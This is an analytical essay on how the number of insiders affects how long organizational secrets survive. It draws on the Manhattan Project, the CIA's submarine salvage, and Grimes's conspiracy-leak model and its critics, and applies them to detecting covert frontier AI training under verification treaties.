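# How the Number of Insiders Affects the Survival of Organizational Secrets

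## What counts as an insider, a leak and an exposed secret

Companies, government agencies and criminal groups sometimes hide an activity from people who could stop it, punish it or copy it. They have to trust everyone who knows, and each additional person might talk. It is harder than it looks to say how much the number of people matters, for example how long a prohibited project would stay hidden if fifty people knew of it.

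That question now also matters for regulating artificial intelligence. Frontier training means training an AI model near the limit of current capability, which takes thousands of specialized chips. Many researchers fear that a much more capable system could escape human control or help someone build a weapon, so a rule might forbid frontier training or require developers to declare it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The paper estimates that DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover runs of that size. Covert frontier training is frontier training that a developer hides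 from an authority that forbids it or requires its declaration.

Scher and colleagues would look for hidden chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, inspections, intelligence work and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds AI research harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes of the past, since data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few chips. With less to see from outside, detection depends more on people who have been inside, which is a reason to take human sources such as whistleblowers seriously.

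### Insiders and informed insiders

An insider is anyone who learns something about a secret by working for or dealing with the organization that keeps it. This includes suppliers and building contractors as well as the chief engineer. An informed insider knows enough to recognize the hidden activity and describe it to someone else.

The two counts can differ greatly. About 130,000 people took part in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. The Atomic Heritage Foundation notes that most of them did not know what their work would produce. As a matter of policy, the project's managers used extensive compartmentalization, which means dividing work and information so that each person knows only what the task requires.

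Some insiders know only part of the secret, which places them between those who know all of it and those who work on it unknowingly. They may be unable to report a violation because they don't recognize it as one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how parties to an AI agreement could check on one another, treats this as a problem that any whistleblower scheme has to solve, because staff need enough information to recognize the signs. But Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, a legal analysis of state secrets, observes that people with partial knowledge can compare notes with a growing number of colleagues and draw better inferences about the rest.

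People who don't know a secret project's purpose can still give something away. In March 1944 the military head of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the atomic bomb, complained of the many rumours in nearby towns. He blamed the thousands of local construction workers who had passed through the site and staff who went into town to shop and spend weekends.

The effective number of insiders is less misleading than a plain headcount because it weights each person by how far their disclosure could expose the whole secret. Suppose that of fifty people on a project, five know everything, fifteen know a part and thirty know nothing that would mean much to an outsider. If a partial account counts as a fifth of a full one and the thirty count for nothing, the effective number is eight. These weights are invented, and anyone using the measure in a real case would have to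 justify their own.

A secret's survival also depends on who knows it. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. At first, only the agency's leadership and a few White House officials know, and they have similar backgrounds and have spent their careers concealing things. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers, whose first duty is to enforce the law, are also told, the secret's prospects change sharply, even though the group has hardly grown. The lawyers may object, and if they cannot stop the plot themselves, they may take their objection to other officials, who then learn of the plot too.

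### Routes to exposure

A leak occurs when an insider deliberately or accidentally reveals a secret to an outsider. Some secrets come out without a leak.

Designers of AI agreements have mostly focused on whistleblowers, insiders who deliberately report wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. It proposes supporting them with asylum guarantees and reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance, and having international inspectors interview AI staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out practical obstacles, since the inspected party might punish the whistleblower and might also block or alter the message. It suggests that employees go in person to a building that the inspecting side has secured.

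In the best-documented case, the Manhattan Project, accidental leaks were more common than leaks made for reasons of conscience. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) draws on the project's official history, whose compilers counted over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people. Most seem to have been loose talk. The same history records about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Investigators followed up even the oddest signs. When several Protestant clergymen in the South preached in 1943 about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium 235, investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago, which they judged harmless.

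An insider may also take the secret to a rival. Theodore Hall, a scientist at Los Alamos, offered his services to Soviet intelligence in November 1944, according to a history on the website of OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos, passed on details of the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. Such a leak is hard to count because the rival has good reason to keep quiet about it and the keepers of the secret may never notice. Aftergood (2014), a researcher on government secrecy, found a 1944 page of the Manhattan Project's internal history that recorded the mistaken belief that prompt action had stopped any substantial information from reaching foreign spies.

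Finally, outsiders can discover a secret on their own. In the early 1970s the CIA built a ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, to lift a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific, and the billionaire Howard Hughes lent his name to a cover story about deep-sea mining. According to the CIA's *Project AZORIAN*, thieves broke into a Hughes office in Los Angeles in June 1974 and took a document that linked him to the agency and the ship. The search for the document drew attention, and by autumn reporters were hearing rumours. The burglars were not insiders, and this part of the story began without anyone on the project disclosing anything.

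In practice, these routes overlap. After a holiday in New Mexico, the journalist John Raper wrote about a guarded "mystery city" called Los Alamos in an article that the *Cleveland Press* printed in March 1944. He put its population at between 5,000 and 6,000, named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge and passed on local reports of huge explosions. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reproduces the article and the reaction of the security officers, who concluded that Raper had combined gossip with an entry in *Who's Who*. The exposure was partly an outsider's discovery and partly the sum of many small accidents by insiders.

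Distinguishing the routes to exposure is still useful because the number of insiders affects them differently. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross, 2022), a philosophical paper on whether large conspiracies must come to light, separates internal threats, such as careless or outraged conspirators, from external ones, such as the press, investigators and observant people with relevant knowledge. Adding insiders increases the internal threats fairly directly. It also increases the external ones, as Pozen argues, because a larger circle produces more communication for outsiders to notice. But a small team that uses a lot of electricity may be more likely to be exposed by its electricity bill than by its members. The per-person leak rate, *p*, is the chance that one informed insider causes exposure in one year, so it covers only internal threats.

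### Why a leak may change nothing

Exposure is the point at which a party able to act on the secret believes it. A leak can fall short because it reaches someone who cannot act, or because someone who could act does not believe it or chooses to hold back. The Manhattan Project had 1,500 leaks but remained hidden from the enemies it most concerned. Raper's article gave any attentive spy the project's location, scale and director, but Wellerstein knows of nothing that the Axis powers did with it. He attributes much of the project's secrecy to luck.

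In the submarine project, an anonymous source told the Soviet Embassy in Washington that the United States was planning the salvage, according to Invention & Technology's *Top Secret*. The Washington Times (2011) reports that the source's letter even gave the name "Glomar". Soviet vessels watched the operation closely. CIA's *The Glomar Explorer* acknowledges that the ship would have been helpless if the Soviets had tried to disrupt the recovery, with no protection within days of it. They did not try, and in August 1974 the ship brought up part of the submarine. The leak had reached the government the secret was being kept from, but it did not stop the work, perhaps because Moscow disbelieved the warning or thought the salvage impossible.

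Newspapers can also hold back. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, a *New York Times* reporter had some details of the project as early as 1973 but dropped his research after a request from CIA director William Colby. The *Los Angeles Times* published a first account on 7 February 1975, but the columnist Jack Anderson did not broadcast much of the story on national radio until 18 March.

Ross uses a different test, counting a conspiracy as exposed only if a reputable news source has affirmed that it exists. This suits his subject because anyone can check whether the test is met. It is the wrong test for a prohibited project, because an inspector may act on unpublished evidence, and a published story may not lead any authority to act.

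Whether a secret counts as exposed therefore depends on who learns it. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, an informant in the British civil service told the Soviets within days of Britain's 1941 decision to begin research on an atomic bomb, and the Soviet spy ring knew of the American project before the FBI did. The American public did not learn of the bomb until August 1945, so the secret was kept from them even though Soviet intelligence already knew it.

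A covert training project could divide its audiences in the same way. Under a purely national ban, a foreign intelligence service that discovered the project might say nothing and try to steal the results. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that supports separate verification efforts by the United States and China. Under such a treaty, the same service would work for one of the parties able to act on the discovery, so the discovery would count as full exposure.

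A secret can also be exposed without a regulator learning all of it. Pozen borrows the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's distinction between a deep secret, whose existence outsiders do not suspect, and a shallow one, where they know that something is being kept from them but not what. Los Alamos was a shallow secret in Santa Fe, where people knew about some scientific project but lost interest after a few months without news. An authority with the power to inspect has less reason to lose interest. If a project's mere existence is the offence, an authority that knows something is being hidden may be close to exposing it.

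### How long the secret has to last

Some secrets have to last for decades, as when the activity never ends or the people behind it could still go to prison. Others need to last only a year or two. The CIA needed its cover story until the submarine was on board. When the press broke the story in 1975, the agency already had part of the wreck, but it cancelled a second attempt, according to Gizmodo. Pozen similarly argues that if the public hears of his hypothetical assassination plot immediately after the killing, the disclosure has come too late to influence anything. Exposure after a forbidden model exists could still lead to punishment or seizure, but it could not prevent the training.

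Even if a secret with many keepers is bound to come out in the long run, as people often say and Ross grants may be so, it may not come out soon, because insiders have reasons to stay silent and investigations take time.

Hazard, the rate at which secrets that have survived so far are exposed, connects the two. If the hazard stays at 10 per cent a year, about ninety of every hundred secrets will survive one year, thirty-five will survive ten and twelve will survive twenty. Fifty informed insiders, each acting independently with a *p* of 0.2 per cent, would produce a hazard of roughly that size. At 2 per cent each, the secret would more likely than not be exposed within a year. Real hazards can change over time, and may be highest when staff quarrel or leave and lower once the work is over.

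Estimating the true value of *p* requires data on real secrets, but only exposed secrets are available to study, which creates selection bias. Ross argues that conspiracies still hidden may have imposed harsher penalties for talking, or chosen more carefully whom to tell. In that case, a leak rate taken from exposed cases would be too high for them. A larger sample would not fix this if it still included only exposed cases. The Manhattan Project and the submarine salvage are also exposed cases, and historians know them in such detail because they stopped being secret long ago.

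## The constant-rate model of leaks and its critics

The simplest way to forecast a secret's survival from the number of people who know it is to assume that each informed insider has the same small risk of exposing it, that this risk is constant from year to year, and that no insider's behaviour affects another's. The forecast then needs only the number of insiders, *N*, the per-person leak rate, *p*, and the number of years the secret has to last, *T*.

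### From one insider to many

Over a single day, one insider's chance of causing exposure is about *p*/365, so the chance of getting through the day without doing so is 1 − *p*/365. Keeping the secret for *T* years means getting through 365*T* such days in a row. Multiplying that many factors together gives a number very close to exp(−*pT*), where exp(*x*) stands for the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The secret survives only if all *N* insiders keep it, and because they act independently, their chances multiply too. The chance of survival is exp(−*NpT*), and the chance of exposure within *T* years is

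1 − exp(−*NpT*).

The hazard in this model is *Np*. With forty informed insiders and a *p* of 0.5 per cent, the hazard is 20 per cent a year, so the chance of exposure is 18 per cent in the first year, 45 per cent within three years and 63 per cent within five. The chance of exposure reaches 50 per cent after 0.69/*Np* years, or about three and a half years in this example.

The chance of a leak depends only on the product of the number of insiders, the leak rate per insider and the time elapsed, so doubling any one of them has the same effect. The model has no critical size above which a secret becomes impossible to keep. A group a tenth as large can expect to keep its secret ten times as long, provided that its members are just as likely to talk.

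### Grimes's version and its correction

David Robert Grimes, a researcher at Oxford, published a version of this model in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), which the BBC, the *Washington Post* and other outlets covered. He wanted a way to tell plausible allegations of conspiracy from outlandish ones. He assumed that conspirators generally try to conceal what they do and that a leak by any one of them is enough to end the conspiracy. He left out discovery by outsiders, which would only add to the risk of exposure.

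Grimes's yearly hazard is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the chance that at least one of *N* people leaks within a year. Using it instead of *Np* makes the chance of exposure within *T* years 1 − exp(−*T*[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ]). The change makes little difference for small groups. With 1,000 people and Grimes's preferred leak rate of 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ a year, his hazard is 0.408 per cent and *Np* is 0.409 per cent.

He used that rate to calculate how soon several alleged conspiracies would have reached a 95 per cent chance of exposure. A faked Moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak in 1965 would have reached it in 3.68 years. The figure was 3.17 years for a cancer cure hidden by the 714,000 staff of eight drug companies, and 26.77 years for a climate hoax confined to about 29,000 published climate scientists.

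Grimes also asked how many people could share a secret with less than a 5 per cent risk of exposure. The answer is about 2,521 people over five years (his table prints 2,531), 1,257 over ten and 125 over a century. The risk passes 5 per cent long before exposure becomes likely. His abstract concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable", but his own formula gives 1,000 people an even chance of exposure only after about 170 years.

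Some secrets concern a single past event and need no new recruits, so the number of people who know shrinks as they die. In the original paper, Grimes calculated the risk up to a given date as if only the people still alive then had known the secret from the start. For 5,000 people whose number halves every ten years, the calculated risk rose to 12 per cent after 14 years and then fell. A cumulative risk cannot fall, since an exposed secret does not become secret again. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out the error three days after publication in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*.

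That March, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with 1 − exp(−∫φ(*t*)d*t*), where φ(*t*) is the hazard at time *t*, integrated from the start of the secret to the date in question. In the example of 5,000 people, the corrected risk never falls and levels off at about 30 per cent. For a single event with participants aged 40 on average, Grimes had originally put the limit for a 5 per cent risk at around 650 people. In the correction, the risk passes 5 per cent within ten years for a group of around 1,328. This is close to the 1,257 for a group of constant size, because few people of that age die within a decade.

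Grimes replied that his main results still stood because they assumed a constant number of insiders. Chris Bauch, the journal's handling editor, added that the error had understated the risk. Martin Robbins, a science writer, answered that the conclusions held only because none of the test cases lasted long enough for deaths to matter. The economist Richard Tol noted that statisticians had published models with changing risks decades earlier. He thought any contribution lay in the data, and that three observations were too few to support a conclusion.

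The corrected formula can also handle a growing number of insiders. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied it to an alleged hoax that would have had to include more researchers every week as papers on the virus appeared. He fitted a curve to the number of publications and assumed three new authors for each. If only the 52,765 staff of twenty public health bodies knew, the chance of exposure would reach 50% after 171 weeks. Adding the researchers reduced this to 50 weeks. People who leave a secret project still know about it, so staff turnover increases *N* even if the number of employees stays the same.

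### Estimating the leak rate from three scandals

To estimate *p*, Grimes used secrets that insiders had exposed and for which he could find both a headcount and a duration. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, then solved his formula for *p*. In the simple model, this gives *p* = 0.69/*NT*.

PRISM was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme for spying on internet users, which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff as insiders, assumed the secret had lasted six years, and estimated the probability of a leak at 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ per insider per year.

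In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed African-American men with syphilis in Alabama from 1932 and withheld penicillin after doctors had shown that it cured the disease. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, brought the study to public attention in 1972. Grimes could not find historical staff numbers for the division responsible, so he used the service's present-day total of 6,700 officers. He counted 25 years from 1947, when, in his view, withholding treatment had made the study unethical. The result was 4.20 × 10⁻⁶.

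His third case was the FBI's forensic laboratory. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors there about unsound methods before the scandal became public in 1998. An official review later found that at least 26 of the laboratory's 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony. Grimes counted 500 forensic staff and a period of six years, because the FBI had known of the problems since at least 1992. His estimate was 2.45 × 10⁻⁴. If he had started from the laboratory's founding in 1932, it would have been 2.11 × 10⁻⁵, less than a tenth as large.

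Where he was unsure, Grimes chose the largest number of people and the longest duration he thought realistic, which lowers *p* and favours the conspirators. He then based his forecasts on the lowest of his three estimates of *p*. At that rate, one person would cause exposure about once in 244,000 years. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that people are not so discreet. The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest. Using it reduces the number of people who can keep a secret for five years at a 5 per cent risk of exposure from 2,521 to about 42, and the number for ten years from 1,257 to about 21.

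Even with an exact headcount, a single exposure would determine the rate only loosely, because under a constant hazard some secrets come out early and others late by chance. A secret that came out after six years is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with any hazard between about 0.4 and 61 per cent a year. Grimes's *p* is also not the true lower bound he calls it, because under his own model half of all secrets come out before the chance of exposure reaches one half, and his method overestimates the rate for those secrets.

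### A ceiling built into the formula

Unlike the hazard *Np*, which is a rate, Grimes's hazard is a probability and cannot exceed one. If a million people each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing exposure in a year, *Np* gives ten expected exposures a year, and the first should come within weeks. Grimes's formula gives the same group a hazard of just under one a year.

With a hazard of one, the chance of exposure reaches 95 per cent after 3.0 years. The formula allows no group, however large, to reach that level sooner, so the largest conspiracies all last between three and four years. For the 411,000 people of the Moon-landing hoax, the formula gives 3.68 years, while a hazard of *Np* gives 1.78 years. For the 714,000 drug-company staff, the figures are 3.17 years and about one year.

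The ceiling also makes the result depend on the unit of time. In the COVID-19 paper, Grimes divided nearly the same yearly rate by 52 to get 7.69 × 10⁻⁸ a week. This raised the maximum hazard from one a year to one a week, which shortened the forecasts for very large groups. One example was an alleged plot by ten telecoms companies, with 2.1 million employees, to hide a link between 5G and the virus. The weekly formula gave a 95 per cent chance of exposure in 20 weeks, while the yearly formula of 2016 would have given about 156 weeks. A hazard of *Np* gives 18 weeks in either unit.

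This defect does not support belief in a vast conspiracy, because correcting it makes such a conspiracy even less likely to last. For groups of tens or hundreds with a small *p*, the ceiling has no meaningful effect.

### Whom to count

A more serious difficulty is that the three scandals determine only the product *Np*. The date of exposure gives a rough idea of the total hazard, but the hazard per person depends on how many people one counts as insiders. Only 28 analysts did the FBI's microscopic hair comparisons, and counting them instead of the 500 forensic staff raises *p* about 18-fold, to 0.44 per cent a year. Grimes had a reason for using the larger number, since Whitehurst's disclosures concerned the whole forensics department, but either count is defensible.

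The number of insiders is more uncertain for PRISM. Grimes acknowledges that far fewer than 30,000 people probably knew of the programme, and Robbins thinks the number could have been in the hundreds or even tens. Snowden was a contractor, so a count of NSA staff may not include the person who exposed the programme.

Grimes calls his large headcounts conservative, and they are if the resulting leak rate is applied to a similar headcount. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of the 30,000 NSA staff knew about PRISM. The other 29,700 had nothing to disclose, so the rate for each informed insider was about 100 times the agency-wide average. That average can be applied to the whole staff of another agency if about one in a hundred know the secret there too, but applying it to fifty people who all know understates their hazard a hundredfold.

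The following table shows how much the results depend on how one counts the people and years in Grimes's three cases. Each row shows the result of one way of counting, with *p* derived by his method and applied to fifty people who all know the secret, for a hazard of *Np*.

| Case and count | People | Years | *p* per year | Risk of exposure in five years for 50 informed insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
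| Tuskegee, from 1932 | 6,700 | 40 | 0.00026% | 0.07% |
| PRISM, all NSA staff | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00041% | 0.1% |
| Tuskegee, from 1947 | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00042% | 0.1% |
| FBI forensic staff, from 1932 | 500 | 66 | 0.0021% | 0.5% |
| FBI forensic staff, from 1992 | 500 | 6 | 0.025% | 5.9% |
| FBI hair analysts, from 1992 | 28 | 6 | 0.44% | 67% |

For the same fifty people, the estimated risk ranges from practically zero to two in three. The last row should carry the most weight for a small team because its count comes closest to including only people who took part in the practice. Its estimate may still be too high, since others in the laboratory could have noticed what the analysts were doing, and Whitehurst was not one of the wrongdoers.

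The same problem arises when the model is applied to an alleged conspiracy. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a philosophical critique of Grimes's work, Hagen (2022) sees no reason why more than a few hundred people could have revealed a faked Moon landing. Replacing 411,000 conspirators with 400 in Grimes's formula raises the time to a 95 per cent chance of exposure from 3.68 years to about 1,800. Hagen also asks why everyone at a drug company would know about a cure suppressed by its managers, let alone the staff of seven competitors.

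Grimes had anticipated part of this. He agreed that *N* should include only people with adequate knowledge of a deception, but argued that in science this means nearly everyone in the field, because other researchers would examine false data and find the fraud. In 2021 he repeated the point in response to the suggestion that only a few people inside each organization need to know. Compartmentalization, he wrote, "fails utterly" in a medical or scientific conspiracy because scientists check one another's claims. Hagen doubts that they check so thoroughly, especially when a result is welcome and fits what they expect. Grimes's argument also does not extend to work that nobody outside the organization can examine, such as a hidden weapons or computing project.

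### How the three secrets actually came out

Another critic, Dentith, argues in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* that each conspiracy theory should be judged on its own evidence. In passages that Hagen quotes, Dentith objects that none of Grimes's three cases fits his model. The model concerns conspirators who leak, but Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst were not conspirators. They discovered wrongdoing by others and reported it.

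Hagen thinks this goes slightly too far, because all three, though not participants, worked within the institutions concerned and so were better placed than the public to find such things out. The relevant *N* is then the number of people in a position to learn of the activity, which is larger than the number of participants and usually much smaller than the number of employees. Hagen considers this number so vague and hard to measure that a study like Grimes's may not be feasible.

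The cases also contradict the assumption that any leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also disclosed relevant information before Snowden did. Congress and some newspapers took notice, but the programme went on. Hagen thinks Snowden differed from these earlier leakers because he had proof. Buxtun tried several times to stop the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. A group of African-American professionals that included Bill Jenkins, a Public Health Service employee, also sent an editorial about the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, without result.

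Failed leaks are compatible with the formula if *p* is the chance that an insider causes exposure, but they show that *p* combines the chance that someone speaks with the chance that a party able to act believes them. Hagen lists several things that affect the second chance, including the evidence available, how easily the whistleblower can be discredited and what interests are at stake. A rate derived from disclosures to the press may therefore be too low for disclosures to an inspector who can go and look, and too high if the inspector has no access and the insider has no documents.

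Hagen also objects that Tuskegee is unlike most alleged conspiracies because the researchers published their findings in medical journals. The patients did not know, but any doctor could have read about the study. He rejects the 1947 starting date too, because the researchers had deceived the men about their illness from the beginning. With all 40 years included, Grimes's method gives a *p* of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, and the five-year limit rises from 2,521 to about 3,950 people, a modest change compared with the effect of the headcounts.

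Hagen goes further, arguing that if 6,700 people kept a secret for 40 years, no calculation can justify dismissing an alleged conspiracy of that size and age. He accepts the figure of 6,700 only for the sake of argument, having called the method behind it a bit silly. A precedent shows that such a secret can be kept, but not how often. This one is also consistent with the model, which at Grimes's preferred rate gives 6,700 people about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years.

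### The secrets that nobody has counted

Hagen builds on two objections by the philosopher David Coady to the common claim that conspiracies tend to fail. The first is that a conspiracy can succeed before it is exposed. This is compatible with the constant-rate model, since *T* can be as short as the scheme requires. The second is that nobody knows what fraction of conspiracies are exposed. This selection bias affects every estimate of *p*.

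Studying only exposed secrets can greatly inflate the estimated hazard. Suppose that every secret has a true hazard of 2 per cent a year and that a researcher studies only those that come out within ten years. About 18 per cent of secrets would do so, half of them in less than four years and nine months. Applying Grimes's method to the median case gives a hazard of about 15 per cent, more than seven times the true one. A lower true hazard would barely change this estimate, which cannot fall below about 14 per cent with a ten-year window, even if almost no secret ever comes out.

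Grimes acknowledged that relying on exposed conspiracies might make his *p* too high. But he thought the true rate was more likely to be higher than his estimate, because his other assumptions were generous and even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly. He also suspected that secrets last mainly because few people know them, and less because those people are unusually discreet.

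The reply has some force, because an inflated headcount could easily lower *p* a hundredfold, which would outweigh the sevenfold error in the example. But the size of the selection error depends on how many secrets stay hidden, which is unknown. Watergate cannot settle the matter because it too was exposed. In a small group where everybody knows the secret, the headcount is not inflated and so cannot offset the selection error. The hair analysts' figure of 0.44 per cent was not lowered in this way, so selection bias may well have made it too high.

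Ross doubts that anyone could measure *p* properly. An experiment would need participants who resemble real conspirators, for example in being willing to deceive and feeling little guilt, and experimenters would have to threaten them with consequences that no ethics board would approve. The best alternative he sees is to wait until enough of today's alleged big conspiracies turn out to be real, then use those as data. His standard is demanding because he wants a rate for conspiracies that have so far escaped all scrutiny. A regulator who wants to know how long a new secret might last could learn something from cases that match less closely.

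### Risks that change over time

The model also depends on *p* staying constant and on insiders acting independently. Grimes inferred independence from his assumptions that conspirators want to keep the secret, that any leak ends it, and that outsiders play no part. Ross points out that the first assumption makes leaks rare but not independent, and that the other two are irrelevant to independence.

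He gives two reasons to expect dependence. The first is that insiders may influence one another. Conspirators at the top may threaten those below them, for example, so one person's silence can help produce another's. The second is that people who have kept a secret for years are more likely than newcomers to keep it for another year, so the hazard should fall with time.

The fall can be considerable even if no individual ever changes. Suppose that half of all secrets face a hazard of 1 per cent a year and the other half 19 per cent. The average is 10 per cent, and if every secret faced that hazard, 37 per cent would last ten years. In the mixed group 53 per cent do, because the riskier secrets tend to come out early. Among those still hidden after ten years, the average hazard is below 4 per cent. Using an average value for an uncertain *p* therefore overstates the risk over long periods,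 though hardly at all over the first year or two.

The hazard can also rise. Grimes concluded that a conspiracy that killed or expelled its own members would probably cause panic and make the rest more likely to talk. He also noted that *p* must vary with how deeply people are invested in the scheme. Robbins suspects that some secrets become less important to protect as the years pass, and points out that papers left in an attic can still expose a secret after the insider who kept them has died.

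### What the silence of insiders can prove

People often use such models to argue that an alleged secret never existed. They reason that if many people had known it, someone would have talked, and nobody has. Ross calls this the argument from loose lips and distinguishes epistemic, alethic and statistical versions.

Ross finds the epistemic version in the philosopher Brian Keeley's essay *Of conspiracy theories* (1999). Keeley wrote that modern bureaucracies contain "too many people with too many different agendas to be easily controlled". On Ross's reading, anyone who knows how many ways a big secret could come out initially has no good reason to believe that a large group could keep one. The alethic version is the bolder claim that any big conspiracy would have come out by now, so the ones still alleged do not exist. Grimes's calculations are the statistical version, which assigns a probability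 to each case.

Hagen thinks Keeley's argument rests largely on incredulity. Keeley could not believe, for instance, that if a federal agency had been involved in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, none of its agents in Oklahoma would have told a lover or a relative. But nobody knows how many secrets people tell at home, and most of those may go no further. Hagen also cites Lee Basham, another philosopher, who argues that powerful institutions employ people practised at keeping secrets and can discredit or win over those who stray. Hagen concedes that Basham's case is far from decisive.

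According to Ross, only the statistical version can rule out a recent conspiracy, because the other two don't give a time by which a secret should have come out. None of the three works against small conspiracies. With Grimes's formula and his preferred *p*, a conspiracy of 100 people takes about 7,327 years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure and has a 4 per cent chance of being exposed within a century. These figures depend heavily on the diluted leak rate. The same 100 people would reach 95 per cent in about 120 years at the rate for the FBI's 500 forensic staff, and in about seven years at the rate for the 28 hair analysts.

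Ross adds that no version addresses the evidence that believers cite for a particular conspiracy. He compares believers to someone who sees their own lottery numbers drawn on television. Winning was very unlikely, but seeing the draw is good evidence that they won. Evidence for a conspiracy may likewise outweigh the low prior odds that a large secret would last.

Under the constant-rate model, if a secret project exists, the chance of hearing nothing for *T* years is exp(−*NpT*). Silence should multiply the odds that the project exists by this factor. For fifty informed insiders and two years of silence, Grimes's preferred rate reduces the odds by less than a tenth of one per cent. The hair analysts' rate, the highest in the table, reduces them by about a third. An authority with other grounds for suspicion, such as unexplained purchases of equipment, would be wrong to drop an inquiry merely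 because no one from a team of that size had come forward.

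## Whether insiders talk less when more people know

The constant-rate model assumes that an insider's decision does not depend on what the others might do. But an insider who knows that forty-nine colleagues could report the same secret may wait for one of them to take the risk. Such waiting lowers the per-person leak rate as the group grows. The insider may instead fear being left to take the blame if a colleague confesses first, and this fear raises the rate as the group grows.

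### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed waiting for someone else to act as a game in which one person's sacrifice benefits a whole group. Suppose *n* insiders all want a secret to come out. Each gains *b* if at least one of them reports it, but anyone who reports it also loses a smaller amount *c*, for example by losing their career. If nobody reports it, they all get nothing. Insiders whom exposure would hurt, perhaps because they own shares in the company, do not count towards *n*.

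A lone insider would report, because *b* − *c* is greater than zero. In a larger group, each insider would rather someone else did it. They could agree on who should report, but it would be hard to discuss this at work without revealing that they are considering it. For people who cannot coordinate, the natural solution is a symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone reports with the same probability *q* and nobody would benefit from changing their own probability.

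People leave a decision to chance only if both options are worth the same to them. Reporting is worth *b* − *c* for certain. Silence is worth *b* if at least one of the other *n* − 1 insiders reports, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹. The two are equal when (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody in the whole group reports is then

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

The following table gives the results for three levels of cost.

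| Insiders who want exposure | Chance that a given insider reports, if *c*/*b* = 0.5 | Chance that nobody reports, if *c*/*b* = 0.1 | if *c*/*b* = 0.5 | if *c*/*b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1% | 25% | 64% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 7.7% | 46% | 78% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 9.5% | 49% | 80% |

In Diekmann's game, adding insiders makes silence slightly more likely. When reporting brings a personal loss equal to half the benefit, the expected number of reports is 1 in a group of two, 0.74 in a group of ten and 0.70 in a group of fifty. In the constant-rate model, the hazard *Np* grows with the number of insiders because *p* stays fixed. In Diekmann's game, each person's chance of reporting falls almost as fast as the number of people rises, so *Np* changes little. The game happens only once, so these figures cover the whole life of the secret, not a single year.

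Beyond about ten people, the cost of reporting matters far more than the number of insiders. In a large group, the chance that nobody reports is close to *c*/*b*. Among fifty insiders, cutting the cost from 80 per cent of the benefit to 10 per cent reduces the chance of silence from 80 per cent to under 10 per cent. Removing forty of the fifty changes that chance by only two percentage points at either cost.

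In 1965, before Diekmann's game, the economist Mancur Olson concluded that the larger a group is, the less likely it is to obtain even a minimal amount of a shared good. *Let George Do It*, a later paper on Diekmann's problem, quotes him.

### What groups do in the laboratory

A similar effect in psychology is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) describes an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) in which subjects witnessed what looked like a seizure. They were less likely to report it when they thought more people were present. Each group contained only one real subject, and the rest were the experimenters' assistants, so the results could not show whether a victim would have been worse off in a larger group.

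Whether each insider talks less is a separate question from whether the group is less likely to leak. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* points out that each person can become much less likely to help before the group as a whole does. If a lone bystander helps half the time, two bystanders are less likely to provide help than one only if each helps less than 29 per cent of the time. With fifty bystanders, each would have to help less than 1.4 per cent of the time.

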